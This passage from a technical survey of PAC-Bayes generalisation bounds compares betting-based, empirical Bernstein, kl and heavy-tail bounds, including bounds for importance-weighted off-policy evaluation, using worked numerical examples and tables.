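This is the inequality of Fan, Grama and Liu behind the un-expected Bernstein lemma. Put x = ℓ_i − L(h), sum, and average over the posterior. The squares then add up to n·(V̂(ρ) + D), where D is the posterior average of (L(h) − L̂(h))², and V̂ here has n in the denominator. Choosing a good λ leads to

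n·|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)|² ≤ C_n·((4/3)·|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| + 2V̂(ρ) + 2D).

Only D still needs a limit, and the first relaxation supplies one. By Pinsker's inequality, D ≤ C_n/(2n) on the same event. (The published proof instead replaces D by the square of the average gap. That quantity is smaller than D, so the step is invalid, but the stated result survives.) Jang and colleagues give the closed form

|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| ≤ √(2C_n·V̂(ρ))/(√n − 2C_n/√n) + 2C_n/(n − 2C_n),

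valid for C_n < n/2. In the running example the two terms are 0.0109 and 0.0118, so the penalty is 0.023 and the Gibbs risk is at most 0.223.

This is an empirical Bernstein bound whose proof does not bound the true variance. Tolstikhin and Seldin's closed form, which relies on such a bound, gave 0.026. Here both relaxations follow from a single event of probability 1 − δ, so the learner can compute both and keep the smaller without splitting δ. Splitting δ in half would add only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to C_n, so most of the improvement does not come from avoiding the split.

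Rounding also loosens the closed form. Solving the quadratic inequality directly with D = C_n/(2n) reduces the penalty to 0.017. The theorem itself gives an even tighter bound. If every predictor in the posterior has losses distributed like B's in the sample, the largest m with G_n(h,m) ≤ 58.17 is 0.2135.

| Consequence of the theorem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| kl relaxation | 0.045 |
| Empirical Bernstein relaxation, published form | 0.023 |
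| Empirical Bernstein relaxation, solved directly | 0.017 |
| No relaxation | 0.0135 |

Bernstein's inequality with a known variance of 0.01 would give about 0.013, so for this distribution, not knowing the variance hardly loosens the bound.

### Computing the bound

In general the predictors in a posterior have different losses, and the learner must consider all the combinations of true means that the theorem allows. The upper bound on the Gibbs risk is the solution of an optimisation problem:

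maximise E_ρ[μ_h] subject to E_ρ[G_n(h,μ_h)] ≤ C_n,

with one unknown μ_h in [0,1] for each predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ the true means satisfy the constraint, so the maximum is at least L(ρ).

The problem is convex. For a fixed share b, the investment form of each factor is a sum of multiples of 1/m and 1/(1 − m). The logarithm of such a sum is convex in m, and adding these logarithms or maximising over b preserves convexity. A standard solver therefore finds the exact answer when the posterior is on finitely many predictors.

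A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many predictors, so the learner has to sample from it. G_n has no upper limit, so a few sampled predictors with very large values can push the sample average far above the posterior average. Jang and colleagues draw K independent groups of predictors and solve the problem for each group with the looser limit e·C_n. By Markov's inequality, a group's average of G_n exceeds e times the posterior average with probability at most 1/e. The probability that this happens in all K groups is at most e^(−K), which is no more than δ if K is at least ln(1/δ). The learner keeps the largest of the K answers and adds a small kl correction for the sampled means.

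Three steps can now fail, so the confidence drops from 1 − δ to 1 − 3δ. Dividing δ by three restores it and raises the penalty only slightly. The factor e raises the penalty much more, from 0.0135 to 0.026 in the running example, however many predictors each group contains. Jang and colleagues note that any constant above 1 can replace e. With 1.1 the penalty is about 0.0145, but the learner needs 43 groups instead of 5. They suggest n² as a reasonable number of predictors per group. At n = 10,000 that is 100 million predictors, each with its own optimal bet on 10,000 losses.

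The betting bound is also difficult to use for training because it has no known closed-form minimiser comparable to the Gibbs posterior. Jang and colleagues leave finding the best posterior as an open problem. A learner can still train with a simpler bound and evaluate the result with the betting bound, since the theorem holds for every posterior.

### Betting as a training loss

Betting can also be used to train a regression model. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, consider labels y in [0,1] and a finite class of M functions, one of which, f*, gives the exact mean of y for every input x. They score a candidate f by how much a gambler could win against it. The gambler sets the stakes using a rival function h from the same class. The stake on each example is proportional to h(x) − f(x), clipped to at most ¼ in absolute value, and the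 payoff is the stake times y − f(x). The betting loss of f is the largest average log-wealth over all rivals, stake sizes and clipping levels. The learner picks the function with the smallest betting loss.

Nobody can expect to win much against f*. A function far from f* has a high betting loss, because f* itself can serve as the rival. Li and Jun proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean absolute difference between the chosen function and f* is at most a constant times

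√(σ²·ln(Mn/δ)/n) + ln(Mn/δ)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the label around f*(x), averaged over inputs. The learner does not need to know or model this variance. Standard results for squared loss have 1 in place of σ². For log loss, Li and Jun proved a bound with the average of f*(x)(1 − f*(x)), the variance of a coin with the same mean. If labels have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, that is 0.25 against a true variance of 0.01. The main term is then five times smaller for the betting loss, apart from constants and logarithms.

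For linear functions of d variables, the main term is of order √(σ²·d·ln(n/δ)/n). The constants are unspecified and σ² is unknown, so these results describe the learning method but do not certify a particular predictor. Minimising a maximum over all rivals is computationally hard, and Li and Jun present no practical algorithm.

### Sharper intervals for a single mean

For one predictor fixed in advance, the KL divergence is zero and the regret of 5.18 is larger than ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.00. At n = 10,000, the regret widens the bound's main term by about 65 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the KL divergence is 50. Recent work on bounds for a single mean therefore tries to avoid the regret.

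Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, observed that a gambler with a fixed number of rounds only needs a wealth of 1/δ and gains nothing by exceeding it. Their gambler therefore recalculates the stake after every round, using the number of rounds left and the factor by which wealth must still grow, and stops on reaching the target. They proved that this never widens an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. For a simpler version that estimates the variance but doesn't recalculate the stake in this way, they proved that the one-sided margin approaches σ·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n), which has no ln n term. Here σ is the standard deviation of a single loss.

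This is still wider than the usual normal approximation. For a two-sided 95 per cent interval, the betting limit is 2.72 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for the normal approximation. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) closes this gap. The gambler's wealth tracks the probability, given the data so far, that the most powerful test for normal data will reject at the end. For independent data with a common distribution, the width converges to the normal one. The guarantee at finite sample sizes also allows dependence, provided that the conditional mean stays the same. The paper also explains that recalculated stakes do not reach the normal width because they reward samples that reach the target early, including some whose final average would not justify rejection.

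These strategies do not transfer directly to PAC-Bayes bounds. The right target would include the KL divergence, which depends on a posterior chosen later. A gambler who aims at a target also often ends with almost nothing, which makes the posterior average of the log-wealth very negative.

For independent data and a fixed sample size, one can drop the regret. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, proved that if all the bets are on the same side of m, the wealth of the best constant bet in hindsight reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This settled a conjecture from 2003. But change of measure requires a bound on the mean of the wealth, and this bound on the tail does not imply one. For example, a variable that exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x ≥ 1 has an infinite mean.

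Norbert Gaffke proposed a different interval in 2005 that is at least as tight on every sample. It includes the end of the range as an extra loss, averages all the losses with random weights, and uses a quantile of that average as the bound. Vlassis and Thomas recently proved that the interval is valid for independent data, but this guarantee does not extend to the dependent data that betting can handle. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) showed in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that its width also converges to that of the normal interval.

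Agrawal and Ramdas keep the regret but reduce it on typical data. Their gambler puts more of the initial wealth on values of λ near zero, where the best bet usually lies when m is the true mean. The regret then grows like ln ln n on typical samples and no faster than ln n on any sample. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot use the ln ln n rate, because the posterior may favour predictors whose samples are atypical.

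## Losses with no upper limit, and importance weights

So far, every upper bound that a learner can compute from the sample alone has required a limit b on the loss. In bounds based on the sample variance, b appears only in a term of order b·ln(1/δ)/n, but no bound can remove that term.

### Why the range has to stay

If a predictor fixed in advance has loss b with probability p and 0 otherwise, a sample of n examples contains only zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When this probability exceeds δ, a bound that fails with probability at most δ must hold on the all-zero sample, so its value there is at least the true loss, pb. This happens for every p below 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, any valid bound is therefore at least about 0.0003b, even when every loss in the sample is zero.

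Searching over predictors raises this minimum. Suppose each of M predictors has a loss of b with probability p, independently of the others. As long as p is below roughly (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, some predictor will show only zeros with probability more than δ. Under a uniform prior, picking that predictor costs a KL divergence of ln M. A bound that depends only on the observed losses and the KL divergence must then be at least about

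b·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n.

With a KL divergence of 50, this is 0.0053b. For b = 1 that hardly matters, but for b = 100 it is 0.53, more than twice the training loss in the running example.

### Bahadur and Savage's theorem

If b is infinite, assuming a finite variance is not enough to get a reliable finite upper bound on the mean from data, as Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956. Their theorem covers any family of distributions that is closed under mixing and contains distributions with arbitrarily large means, such as all distributions on [0,∞) with finite variance. If an upper bound on the mean, computed from n examples, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in the family, then the bound is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever of those distributions generated the data.

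The proof uses unseen outliers again. Let F be the true distribution and m any number. Consider a mixture that draws from F with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a distribution whose mean is large enough to bring the mixture's mean above m. Under the mixture, U must be at least m with probability at least 1 − δ. But all n examples come from F with probability at least 1 − nη, so under F, U must be at least m with probability at least 1 − δ − nη. Since η can be arbitrarily small and m arbitrarily large, U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ under F.

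For example, a predictor might have a loss of a billion on one example in a million. These rare examples add 1,000 to its true loss and leave the variance of the loss finite, but a sample of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them.

A finite bound requires outside knowledge that limits how large the mean can be, such as a limit on the second moment.

### A known second moment

Losses are usually nonnegative, so a huge loss in the sample raises the training loss and cannot cause it to underestimate the expected loss. Only huge losses that the sample missed can do that, and a bound on the second moment limits how much they contribute to the expected loss.

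For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Put x = λℓ and take means. With q(h) for the expected squared loss, every λ > 0 satisfies

E[exp(−λℓ)] ≤ 1 − λL(h) + λ²q(h)/2 ≤ exp(−λL(h) + λ²q(h)/2).

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use this inequality, which they trace to Maurer, for sums of nonnegative weights. In the general PAC-Bayes template it gives, for a fixed λ and with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors,

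L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λq(ρ)/2 + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

If the learner knows that q(h) ≤ m₂ for every predictor, the best λ gives a penalty of √(2m₂(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n). This penalty has the usual 1/√n rate and doesn't require an upper limit on the loss.

Haddouche and Guedj obtain a similar bound as a corollary of their martingale theorem. Their bound also contains the observed second moment, which is unnecessary when the losses are nonnegative. For squared error, the data need a finite fourth moment, because the second moment of the loss is the mean of a fourth power. Haddouche and Guedj suggest instead that finite variance is enough if the posteriors have bounded means and variances.

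As before, the best λ depends on the KL divergence. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* handles this by dividing the possible KL values into intervals of length 1. Each interval gets its own λ and its own share of δ, and the shares shrink like 1/k² for the kth interval. As Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, summarise the result, KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) becomes

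1.1·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(10eπ²/δ),

where π inside the logarithm is the number 3.14…. In the running example this raises 53 to 63.6. If the learner knew that the second moment was at most 0.05, its true value for predictor B, the penalty would be 0.025. A cautious limit of 0.2 would double it.

The learner in the running example clipped the squared error at 1. If the error were not clipped, and the prediction errors were normally distributed with mean zero and variance 0.20, the squared error would have a second moment of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 and the penalty would be 0.039. This is smaller than the penalty of 0.054 in McAllester's bound for clipped losses, but only because the learner knows how heavy the tails are.

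### Losses with infinite variance

A finite second moment isn't essential either. Suppose the learner knows only that the mean of ℓ^p is at most m_p, for some p between 1 and 2. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, build on a result that Aminian proved earlier the same year. For one predictor with nonnegative losses it becomes

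P(L(h) − L̂(h) > t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p)·n·t^(p/(p−1))/m_p^(1/(p−1))).

A short calculation gives the same constants. For x ≥ 0, 1 − exp(−x) is at most both 1 and x, hence at most x^(p−1). Integrating from 0 gives exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p, which replaces the quadratic inequality above. The rest of the argument carries over, including the change of measure. For the best λ, the resulting PAC-Bayes penalty is

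m_p^(1/p)·[(p/(p − 1))·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n]^((p−1)/p).

At p = 2 this is the second-moment bound. At p = 1.5 the penalty shrinks like n^(−1/3), so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 at p = 2.

This slower rate is unavoidable because a sample can miss rare, large losses. An event with probability s = ln(1/δ)/n is absent from the sample with probability about δ. The moment limit allows a loss of (m_p/s)^(1/p) on this event, which adds m_p^(1/p)·s^((p−1)/p) to the true loss. For a single predictor, the penalty is never more than 1.45 times this amount.

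Eshima and colleagues extend the inequality from averages to other functions of independent examples. McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one example can change the function's value. Theirs requires only a limit on the pth moment of how much the value could rise if one example changed. For the negative of the training loss, this rise is at most ℓ_k/n, however large ℓ_k is. They apply the result to the median of several group means, and to bounds that hold for every predictor in an infinite class. Those bounds measure the size of the class by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well its predictors can fit random noise, rather than by a KL divergence.

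No comparable bound exists in the other direction. Eshima and colleagues point out that one extreme observation can dominate a heavy-tailed average, so the probability that the training loss is far too high may fall only polynomially.

### Clipping and truncated means

A learner that knows the loss's p-th moment, m_p, for some p > 2 can use it by clipping the loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, following Alquier's doctoral thesis, split the loss at a threshold t into min(ℓ,t) and the excess above t. The first part has range t, so an ordinary range-based bound applies. The excess has a mean of at most m_p/((p − 1)t^(p−1)). Raising t increases the range but reduces the excess, and the best choice of t gives a term of order n^(−(p−1)/p). This is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows.

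Clipping gives a faster rate, but its bound multiplies the training loss by a factor greater than 1. With a training loss of 0.20 and m₂ = 0.05, the total penalty is about 0.10, four times that of the direct second-moment bound. Clipping does better when the training loss is close to zero. If the training loss is exactly zero and the fourth moment is at most 0.014, clipping gives 0.011. The direct bound would have to use m₂ ≤ √0.014 ≈ 0.118, which gives 0.039.

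(The published theorems drop losses above t instead of clipping them. The excess then also includes t·P(ℓ > t), which the proof leaves out, so for p > 2 the printed constant is too small. Clipping restores it.)

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also derive a bound from a known limit σ² on the variance. The second moment equals the variance plus the squared mean, so the unknown L(ρ) appears on both sides of the bound, and one can solve for it. True losses may differ between predictors in the posterior, and their proof omits this spread, which has to be added to σ². If the spread is negligible, the bound depends on ln(1/δ), whereas the chi-squared bound for finite variance contains 1/δ. In one of their comparisons, with a training loss of 0.025, σ² = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.025 and a chi-squared divergence of 200, the new bound limits the Gibbs risk to 0.17 and the chi-squared bound limits it to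 0.92.

A smoother alternative to clipping is Olivier Catoni's truncated mean. It replaces the training loss by

L̂_s(h) = (s/n)·Σψ(ℓ_i/s),

where s is a scale and ψ is close to the identity near zero but grows much more slowly for large values. The requirement on ψ is

−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2).

One choice of ψ(x) is x − x³/6 up to x = √2, and the constant 2√2/3 after that. The left-hand inequality implies that the mean of exp(−ψ(ℓ/s)) is at most 1 − L(h)/s + q(h)/(2s²). The second-moment bound uses the same estimate, with s = 1/λ, so the learner needs the same knowledge and incurs the same penalty.

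The advantage is that a single extreme loss barely changes the estimate. With m₂ = 1 and a KL divergence of 50, the best s at n = 10,000 is about 9.7. A single loss of 1,000 would add 0.1 to the ordinary training loss but less than 0.001 to the truncated one. One extreme example is therefore less likely to make the learner reject a good predictor. The right-hand inequality also prevents the truncated mean from being far too high, which is not guaranteed for the ordinary mean of heavy-tailed losses. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* uses this kind of estimate to choose a posterior. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, its theorem assumes limits on the second and third moments.

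### A range for each predictor

Sometimes the loss is unbounded only because the weights of a model can be arbitrarily large. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, therefore let the range depend on the predictor. They assume a known function K with ℓ ≤ K(h) on every example. In linear regression with absolute error, if inputs have length at most B and labels are at most C₀ in absolute value, then K(h) = B‖h‖ + C₀. One version of their bound is

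L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (1/√n)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_π[exp(K(h)²/2)]).

The rate is 1/√n, but the KL divergence is outside the root, so in the running example the penalty would be at least 0.53. The last term is also infinite unless the prior makes large weights rare enough, which for a Gaussian prior means a standard deviation below 1/B. With inputs of length 1, the running example's prior just fails this condition. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to each predictor gives K(h)²/8 instead of K(h)²/2, which raises the limit on the standard deviation to 2/B.

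Haddouche and colleagues also combine K(h) with truncation. This keeps the exponential average finite for any prior if the truncated loss has an upper limit, but it adds to the bound the posterior average of K(h) over predictors whose K(h) exceeds the threshold. A later corollary by Haddouche and Guedj avoids the exponential average by bounding the second moment by K(h)². K(h)² then enters the bound only through its posterior average, which the learner can keep small by choosing a posterior with moderate weights.

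### Evaluating a policy from logged decisions

Importance weights are a case where the learner does know something about the tails. Suppose a website has recorded 10,000 visits. On each visit it showed one of 20 offers, chosen at random with equal probability, and recorded a reward r between 0 and 1. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well a different policy for choosing offers would have done, without trying it out.

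Let p₀(a) be the probability that the old (logging) policy chooses action a, and p(a) the probability that the new (target) policy does. The value v of the target policy is its expected reward. Each logged example has a reward r and an importance weight w = p(a)/p₀(a). Weighting by w turns an average over the logging policy into an average over the target policy, so E[w] = 1 and E[wr] = v. The importance-sampling estimate, the average of wr over the log, is therefore unbiased.

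If every action has a logging probability of at least ε, the weights can reach 1/ε. A policy that always shows one offer has weights of 20 on about 500 visits and 0 on the others. A Hoeffding bound with range 20 has a penalty of 0.245 at δ = 0.05, even for a policy fixed in advance.

The site wants a lower limit on v, so it must guard against an estimate that is too high. One way is to count missed rewards as losses. Since E[w] = 1, v equals 1 − E[w(1 − r)]. Because w(1 − r) is nonnegative, the second-moment bound applies, with m₂ = E[w²] as an upper limit on the second moment. E[w²] is the sum of p(a)²/p₀(a) over all actions. It does not depend on the rewards, so the site can compute it from the two policies, which it knows. Here E[w²] is 20, and the penalty is √(2 × 20 × 3.00/10,000) ≈ 0.110.

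If decisions depend on a context, such as the visitor's location, the site can compute this sum for each context. The average of these sums depends on the unknown distribution of contexts, but it never exceeds 1/ε.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A common alternative is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

v̂ = Σw_i·r_i / Σw_i.

Statisticians call this a self-normalised estimator. It differs from a self-normalised inequality, which divides an estimator's error by a random measure of spread. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári apply such an inequality to this estimator.

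In the example, v̂ is the average reward on the 500 visits that showed the chosen offer. If every reward were 1, v̂ would be 1, while the unbiased estimate would be 20 times the share of visits that showed the offer, and would have a standard deviation of 0.044. v̂ always stays between 0 and 1, however large the weights are, but it is usually biased, because the mean of a ratio is not the ratio of the means.

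Since v̂ is not a sum of independent terms, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use their Efron–Stein proxy. Let w̃_k be the weight of example k divided by the sum of all weights. Removing example k changes v̂ by w̃_k times the difference between r_k and the estimate from the other examples. That difference is at most 1 in absolute value, so the change is at most w̃_k. Replacing the example means removing it and adding a fresh one, with normalised weight ũ_k. By the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the Efron–Stein proxy is at most 2V_W, where

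V_W = Σ_k E[w̃_k² + ũ_k² | w_1, …, w_k].

V_W contains weights but no rewards. In this setting, which has no contexts, the policies determine the distribution of the weights, so the learner can compute the conditional expectations exactly or by simulation. The earlier bound for unbounded losses was only semi-empirical because it contained an unknown moment, but here the learner can calculate the corresponding quantity. The weights need no upper limit, and the learner doesn't have to tune a clipping threshold.

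V_W is closely related to the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted sample. It is of order 1/n if all weights are 1, and of order 1 if one example has nearly all the weight. In the website example, the effective sample size is about 500 and V_W is about 0.004.

The resulting penalty is 0.33, which is larger than Hoeffding's. If the average reward is 0.8 and every reward is 0 or 1, the variance of v̂ is about 0.16/500 = 0.00032, while the proxy 2V_W is 0.008, or 25 times as much. The proxy is larger because the proof replaces every difference between rewards with 1, also counts the fresh example, and doubles the total. It would still be 0.008 if all rewards were equal.

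A further correction for the bias uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−x), the sum of the nonnegative weights is at least n − √(2xn·E[w²]). Kuzborskij and Szepesvári also use this limit on the sum to simplify V_W, but the simplified version holds only with probability 1 − (n + 1)·exp(−x). At n = 10,000 this requires x ≈ 12, which makes the lower limit on v zero for the website.

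### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues introduced a simpler method called logarithmic smoothing in 2024. It replaces each term w·r with ln(1 + λwr)/λ for some λ > 0. This is close to w·r when λwr is small, but grows only logarithmically for large weights.

The bound follows from one observation. The mean of 1 + λwr is exactly 1 + λv, so the product of (1 + λw_i·r_i)/(1 + λv) over the sample has mean 1. Applying change of measure to its logarithm, with one policy for each h, gives

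ln(1 + λv(ρ)) ≥ E_ρ[(1/n)·Σln(1 + λw_i·r_i)] − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors. Moving the posterior average inside the logarithm on the left is valid because the logarithm is concave. Each factor also equals 1 + λ′(w_i·r_i − v), where λ′ = λ/(1 + λv), so this is a gambler's wealth from a constant bet against the true value.

The right-hand side is fully empirical. It requires no limit on the weights and no knowledge of their moments or of how contexts are distributed. This does not contradict Bahadur and Savage's theorem, because the bound is a lower limit on the mean of a nonnegative quantity, and large values missing from the sample can only make the true mean higher. An upper limit on v would again require outside knowledge such as E[w²].

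The next table compares the methods for one policy fixed in advance. In the first case the weights are 0 or 20, as on the website. In the second, the target policy chooses a rare action with probability 0.001, while the logging policy chose it with probability 0.000001, so that action has a weight of 1,000. The policies are otherwise nearly the same, so the other weights are close to 1. Every reward is 0 or 1, the average observed reward is 0.8, and the rare action happens not to appear in the second log. Free parameters are set to values that work well in these cases.

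| Method | Weights of 0 or 20 | Weights near 1, rarely 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding with range 1/ε or 1,000 | 0.245 | 12.2 |
| Second moment of w, applied to w(1 − r) | 0.110 | 0.035 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, before the bias correction | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.092 | 0.010 |

In the second case a range-based bound is useless, although the large weights hardly matter in practice. In the first case the 500 relevant visits all have the same weight, so one can average their rewards and apply Hoeffding's inequality with n = 500. This gives 0.055, which is better than all four of the other methods, and it is simpler. It can't be used when the weights vary.

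### Choosing the best policy

The site's operators usually want to use the log to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) treats the policy as the posterior. The prior is a distribution over actions, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy is from the prior. The logging policy may change over time, as long as its probabilities are known and never fall below ε.

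They start from two older bounds for the importance-sampling estimate. With the best λ, the one based on Hoeffding's lemma is

|v − v̂| ≤ (1/ε)·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

where v̂ now stands for the unbiased estimate. The one based on Bernstein's inequality is

|v − v̂| ≤ √(8(e − 2)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/(nε)).

If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the first penalty grows a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The difference arises because the weights can be as large as 1/ε, but their second moment is also at most 1/ε, not 1/ε². (The Bernstein bound holds for λ up to nε. The printed condition, λ below 1, would make it larger than 1 at any useful confidence level. It also uses 2/ε as a limit on the variance, where 1/ε would do.)

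Here too the learner cannot know the best λ in advance, so Gouverneur and colleagues divide the possible KL values into intervals, as in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*. For the Hoeffding version this gives

|v − v̂| ≤ (1/ε)·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4π/(3δ)))/n),

where π inside the logarithm is again 3.14…. The rate is the same, but the constant is larger by a factor of at least √2.

Suppose the website starts from a uniform prior and picks the best of its 20 offers, so the KL divergence is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With an observed average reward of 0.8 as before, the penalties are:

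| Method | Penalty for the chosen offer |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, best λ | 0.37 |
| Hoeffding, λ removed | 0.55 |
| Bernstein, best λ | 0.28 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, before the bias correction | 0.41 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.13 |

The figure for Kuzborskij and Szepesvári uses 2V_W to correct their PAC-Bayes theorem for weighted importance sampling, which has V_W. The proof for a single policy gives 2V_W, and the same argument requires the factor of 2 in the PAC-Bayes theorem.

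Removing λ doesn't help in this example. Under a uniform prior over 20 offers, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 20, so the site can set λ for that value before looking at the rewards and obtain a penalty of at most 0.37 for any policy. A bound without λ is more useful when the KL divergence can vary widely, as it can for policies with many adjustable weights.

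## When the variance bound is tighter: conditions and measurements

At least eleven computable bounds apply to the running example. Each adds a penalty to the training loss, which is 0.20, and the largest penalty is about four times the smallest.

| Bound | Penalty | Computable from the sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, squared losses, corrected | 0.057 | Yes |
| McAllester-type | 0.054 | Yes |
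| PAC-Bayes-kl | 0.045 | Yes |
| Un-expected Bernstein, squared losses | 0.027 | Yes |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, closed form | 0.026 | Yes |
| Betting, published closed form | 0.023 | Yes |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, solved numerically | 0.020 | Yes |
| Betting, relaxation solved directly | 0.017 | Yes |
| Un-expected Bernstein, centred losses | 0.016 | Yes |
| Delyon's weights, estimated variance | 0.016 | Yes |
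| Betting, full theorem | 0.0135 | Yes, by numerical optimisation |
| Efron–Stein proxy, true variance | 0.015 | No |
| Bernstein, true variance | 0.013 | No |
| Delyon's weights, true variance | 0.0106 | No |

At a sample variance of 0.01, all but one of the bounds that use a variance or second moment are much tighter than the kl bound. However, this variance is only a sixteenth of the largest that a mean loss of 0.20 allows.

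### Where the bounds cross

The next table keeps the training loss, sample size and KL divergence fixed and changes only the sample variance. In the last row, every loss is 0 or 1.

| Sample variance | Tolstikhin and Seldin, closed form | Betting, closed form | Betting, solved directly | PAC-Bayes-kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
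| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.045 |

Tolstikhin and Seldin's closed form crosses the kl bound at a variance of about 0.067, the betting closed form at 0.095, and the same betting relaxation without the final rounding at 0.144. Algebraic simplification therefore accounts for more than half of the range in which the published betting formula is looser than the kl bound.

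The learner can compute both relaxations of the betting theorem and keep the smaller, so it doesn't need to know in advance which will be tighter. Someone who prefers Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound can instead split δ between it and the kl bound, which raises the kl penalty only from 0.0454 to 0.0457.

### The 0.7 rule

Tolstikhin and Seldin give a rule of thumb for when to expect a gain. They compare the main term of their bound, with c₁ close to 1 and the variance known accurately, to the main term of the relaxed kl bound:

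2·√((e − 2)·V̂(ρ)·C/n) < √(2·L̂(ρ)·C/n).

Squaring both sides and cancelling C/n leaves

V̂(ρ) < L̂(ρ)/(2(e − 2)) ≈ 0.7·L̂(ρ).

For a training loss of 0.20 the threshold would be 0.139, about twice the actual crossing at 0.067. Part of the discrepancy comes from the grid ratio. With c₁ = 1.15, as in the experiments, the coefficient 0.7 becomes 0.60 and the threshold falls to 0.120. The rule also uses a relaxation of the kl bound. In large samples the main term of the exact bound is √(2·L̂(ρ)(1 − L̂(ρ))·C/n), which lowers the threshold by a further 20%, to 0.096. The rest of the discrepancy comes from the margin for estimating the variance, which vanishes as n grows.

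Because the rule omits the factor 1 − L̂(ρ), it can lead to choosing the looser bound. For example, a classifier with a 40 per cent error rate has a loss variance of 0.24, which is 0.6 times its mean loss. Following the rule would mean choosing the variance bound, but the kl bound is tighter because the losses are Bernoulli.

The number 0.7 also depends on the proof. It comes from the constant e − 2, which a learner can replace with a value close to ½ when the best λ is small. In large samples, the threshold then becomes L̂(ρ)(1 − L̂(ρ)), the highest possible variance, so the main term of a variance bound with this smaller constant is never worse than that of the kl bound. Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, which uses e − 2, can remain up to 1.2 times looser than the kl bound however large the sample is.

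### Small samples and large divergences

The upper bound on the true variance includes a term 2c₂C₂/(n − 1) that does not depend on the observed losses. In small samples this term dominates. Here are the penalties when the sample variance stays at 0.01 and the KL divergence at 50:

| Sample size | Tolstikhin and Seldin, closed form | Betting, closed form | Betting, solved directly | PAC-Bayes-kl |
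|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| 2,000 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.106 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0046 | 0.0039 | 0.0140 |

At n = 1,000, Tolstikhin and Seldin's penalty would be 0.156 even with zero sample variance, so no sample with a mean loss of 0.20 could make their closed form tighter than the kl bound. Solving the relaxation directly already gives a tighter bound than kl at this sample size, so much of the looseness again comes from the closed forms.

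A large KL divergence has the same effect as a small sample, because the bounds depend mainly on C/n. With a divergence of 500 and n = 10,000, the penalty is 0.165 in Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound and 0.145 in the kl bound.

Tolstikhin and Seldin computed the ratio of the two penalties for a KL divergence of 18 and sample sizes of 1,000 and 4,000. The ratio ranged from slightly above 0.3 to slightly above 2.5, depending on the mean and variance.

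### Regression experiments

The experiments used linear regression with absolute error, with inputs scaled to length at most 1, labels scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, and weight vectors limited to length at most 0.5. These limits keep the loss in [0,1]. The prior was uniform over the ball of allowed weights. The posterior was uniform over a ball of radius 0.05 around the fitted weights, with just enough regularisation in the fit to keep this ball inside the ball of allowed weights.

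The artificial data came from passing a linear function through a steep S-shaped curve and adding noise of at most 0.1. No linear model can follow such a curve, so the losses had a substantial mean but varied little. In averages over ten data sets, with 2 to 6 inputs, the variance bound was tighter than the kl bound except below about 1,000 samples.

They then tried three public data sets, training on four fifths of the examples and testing on the rest.

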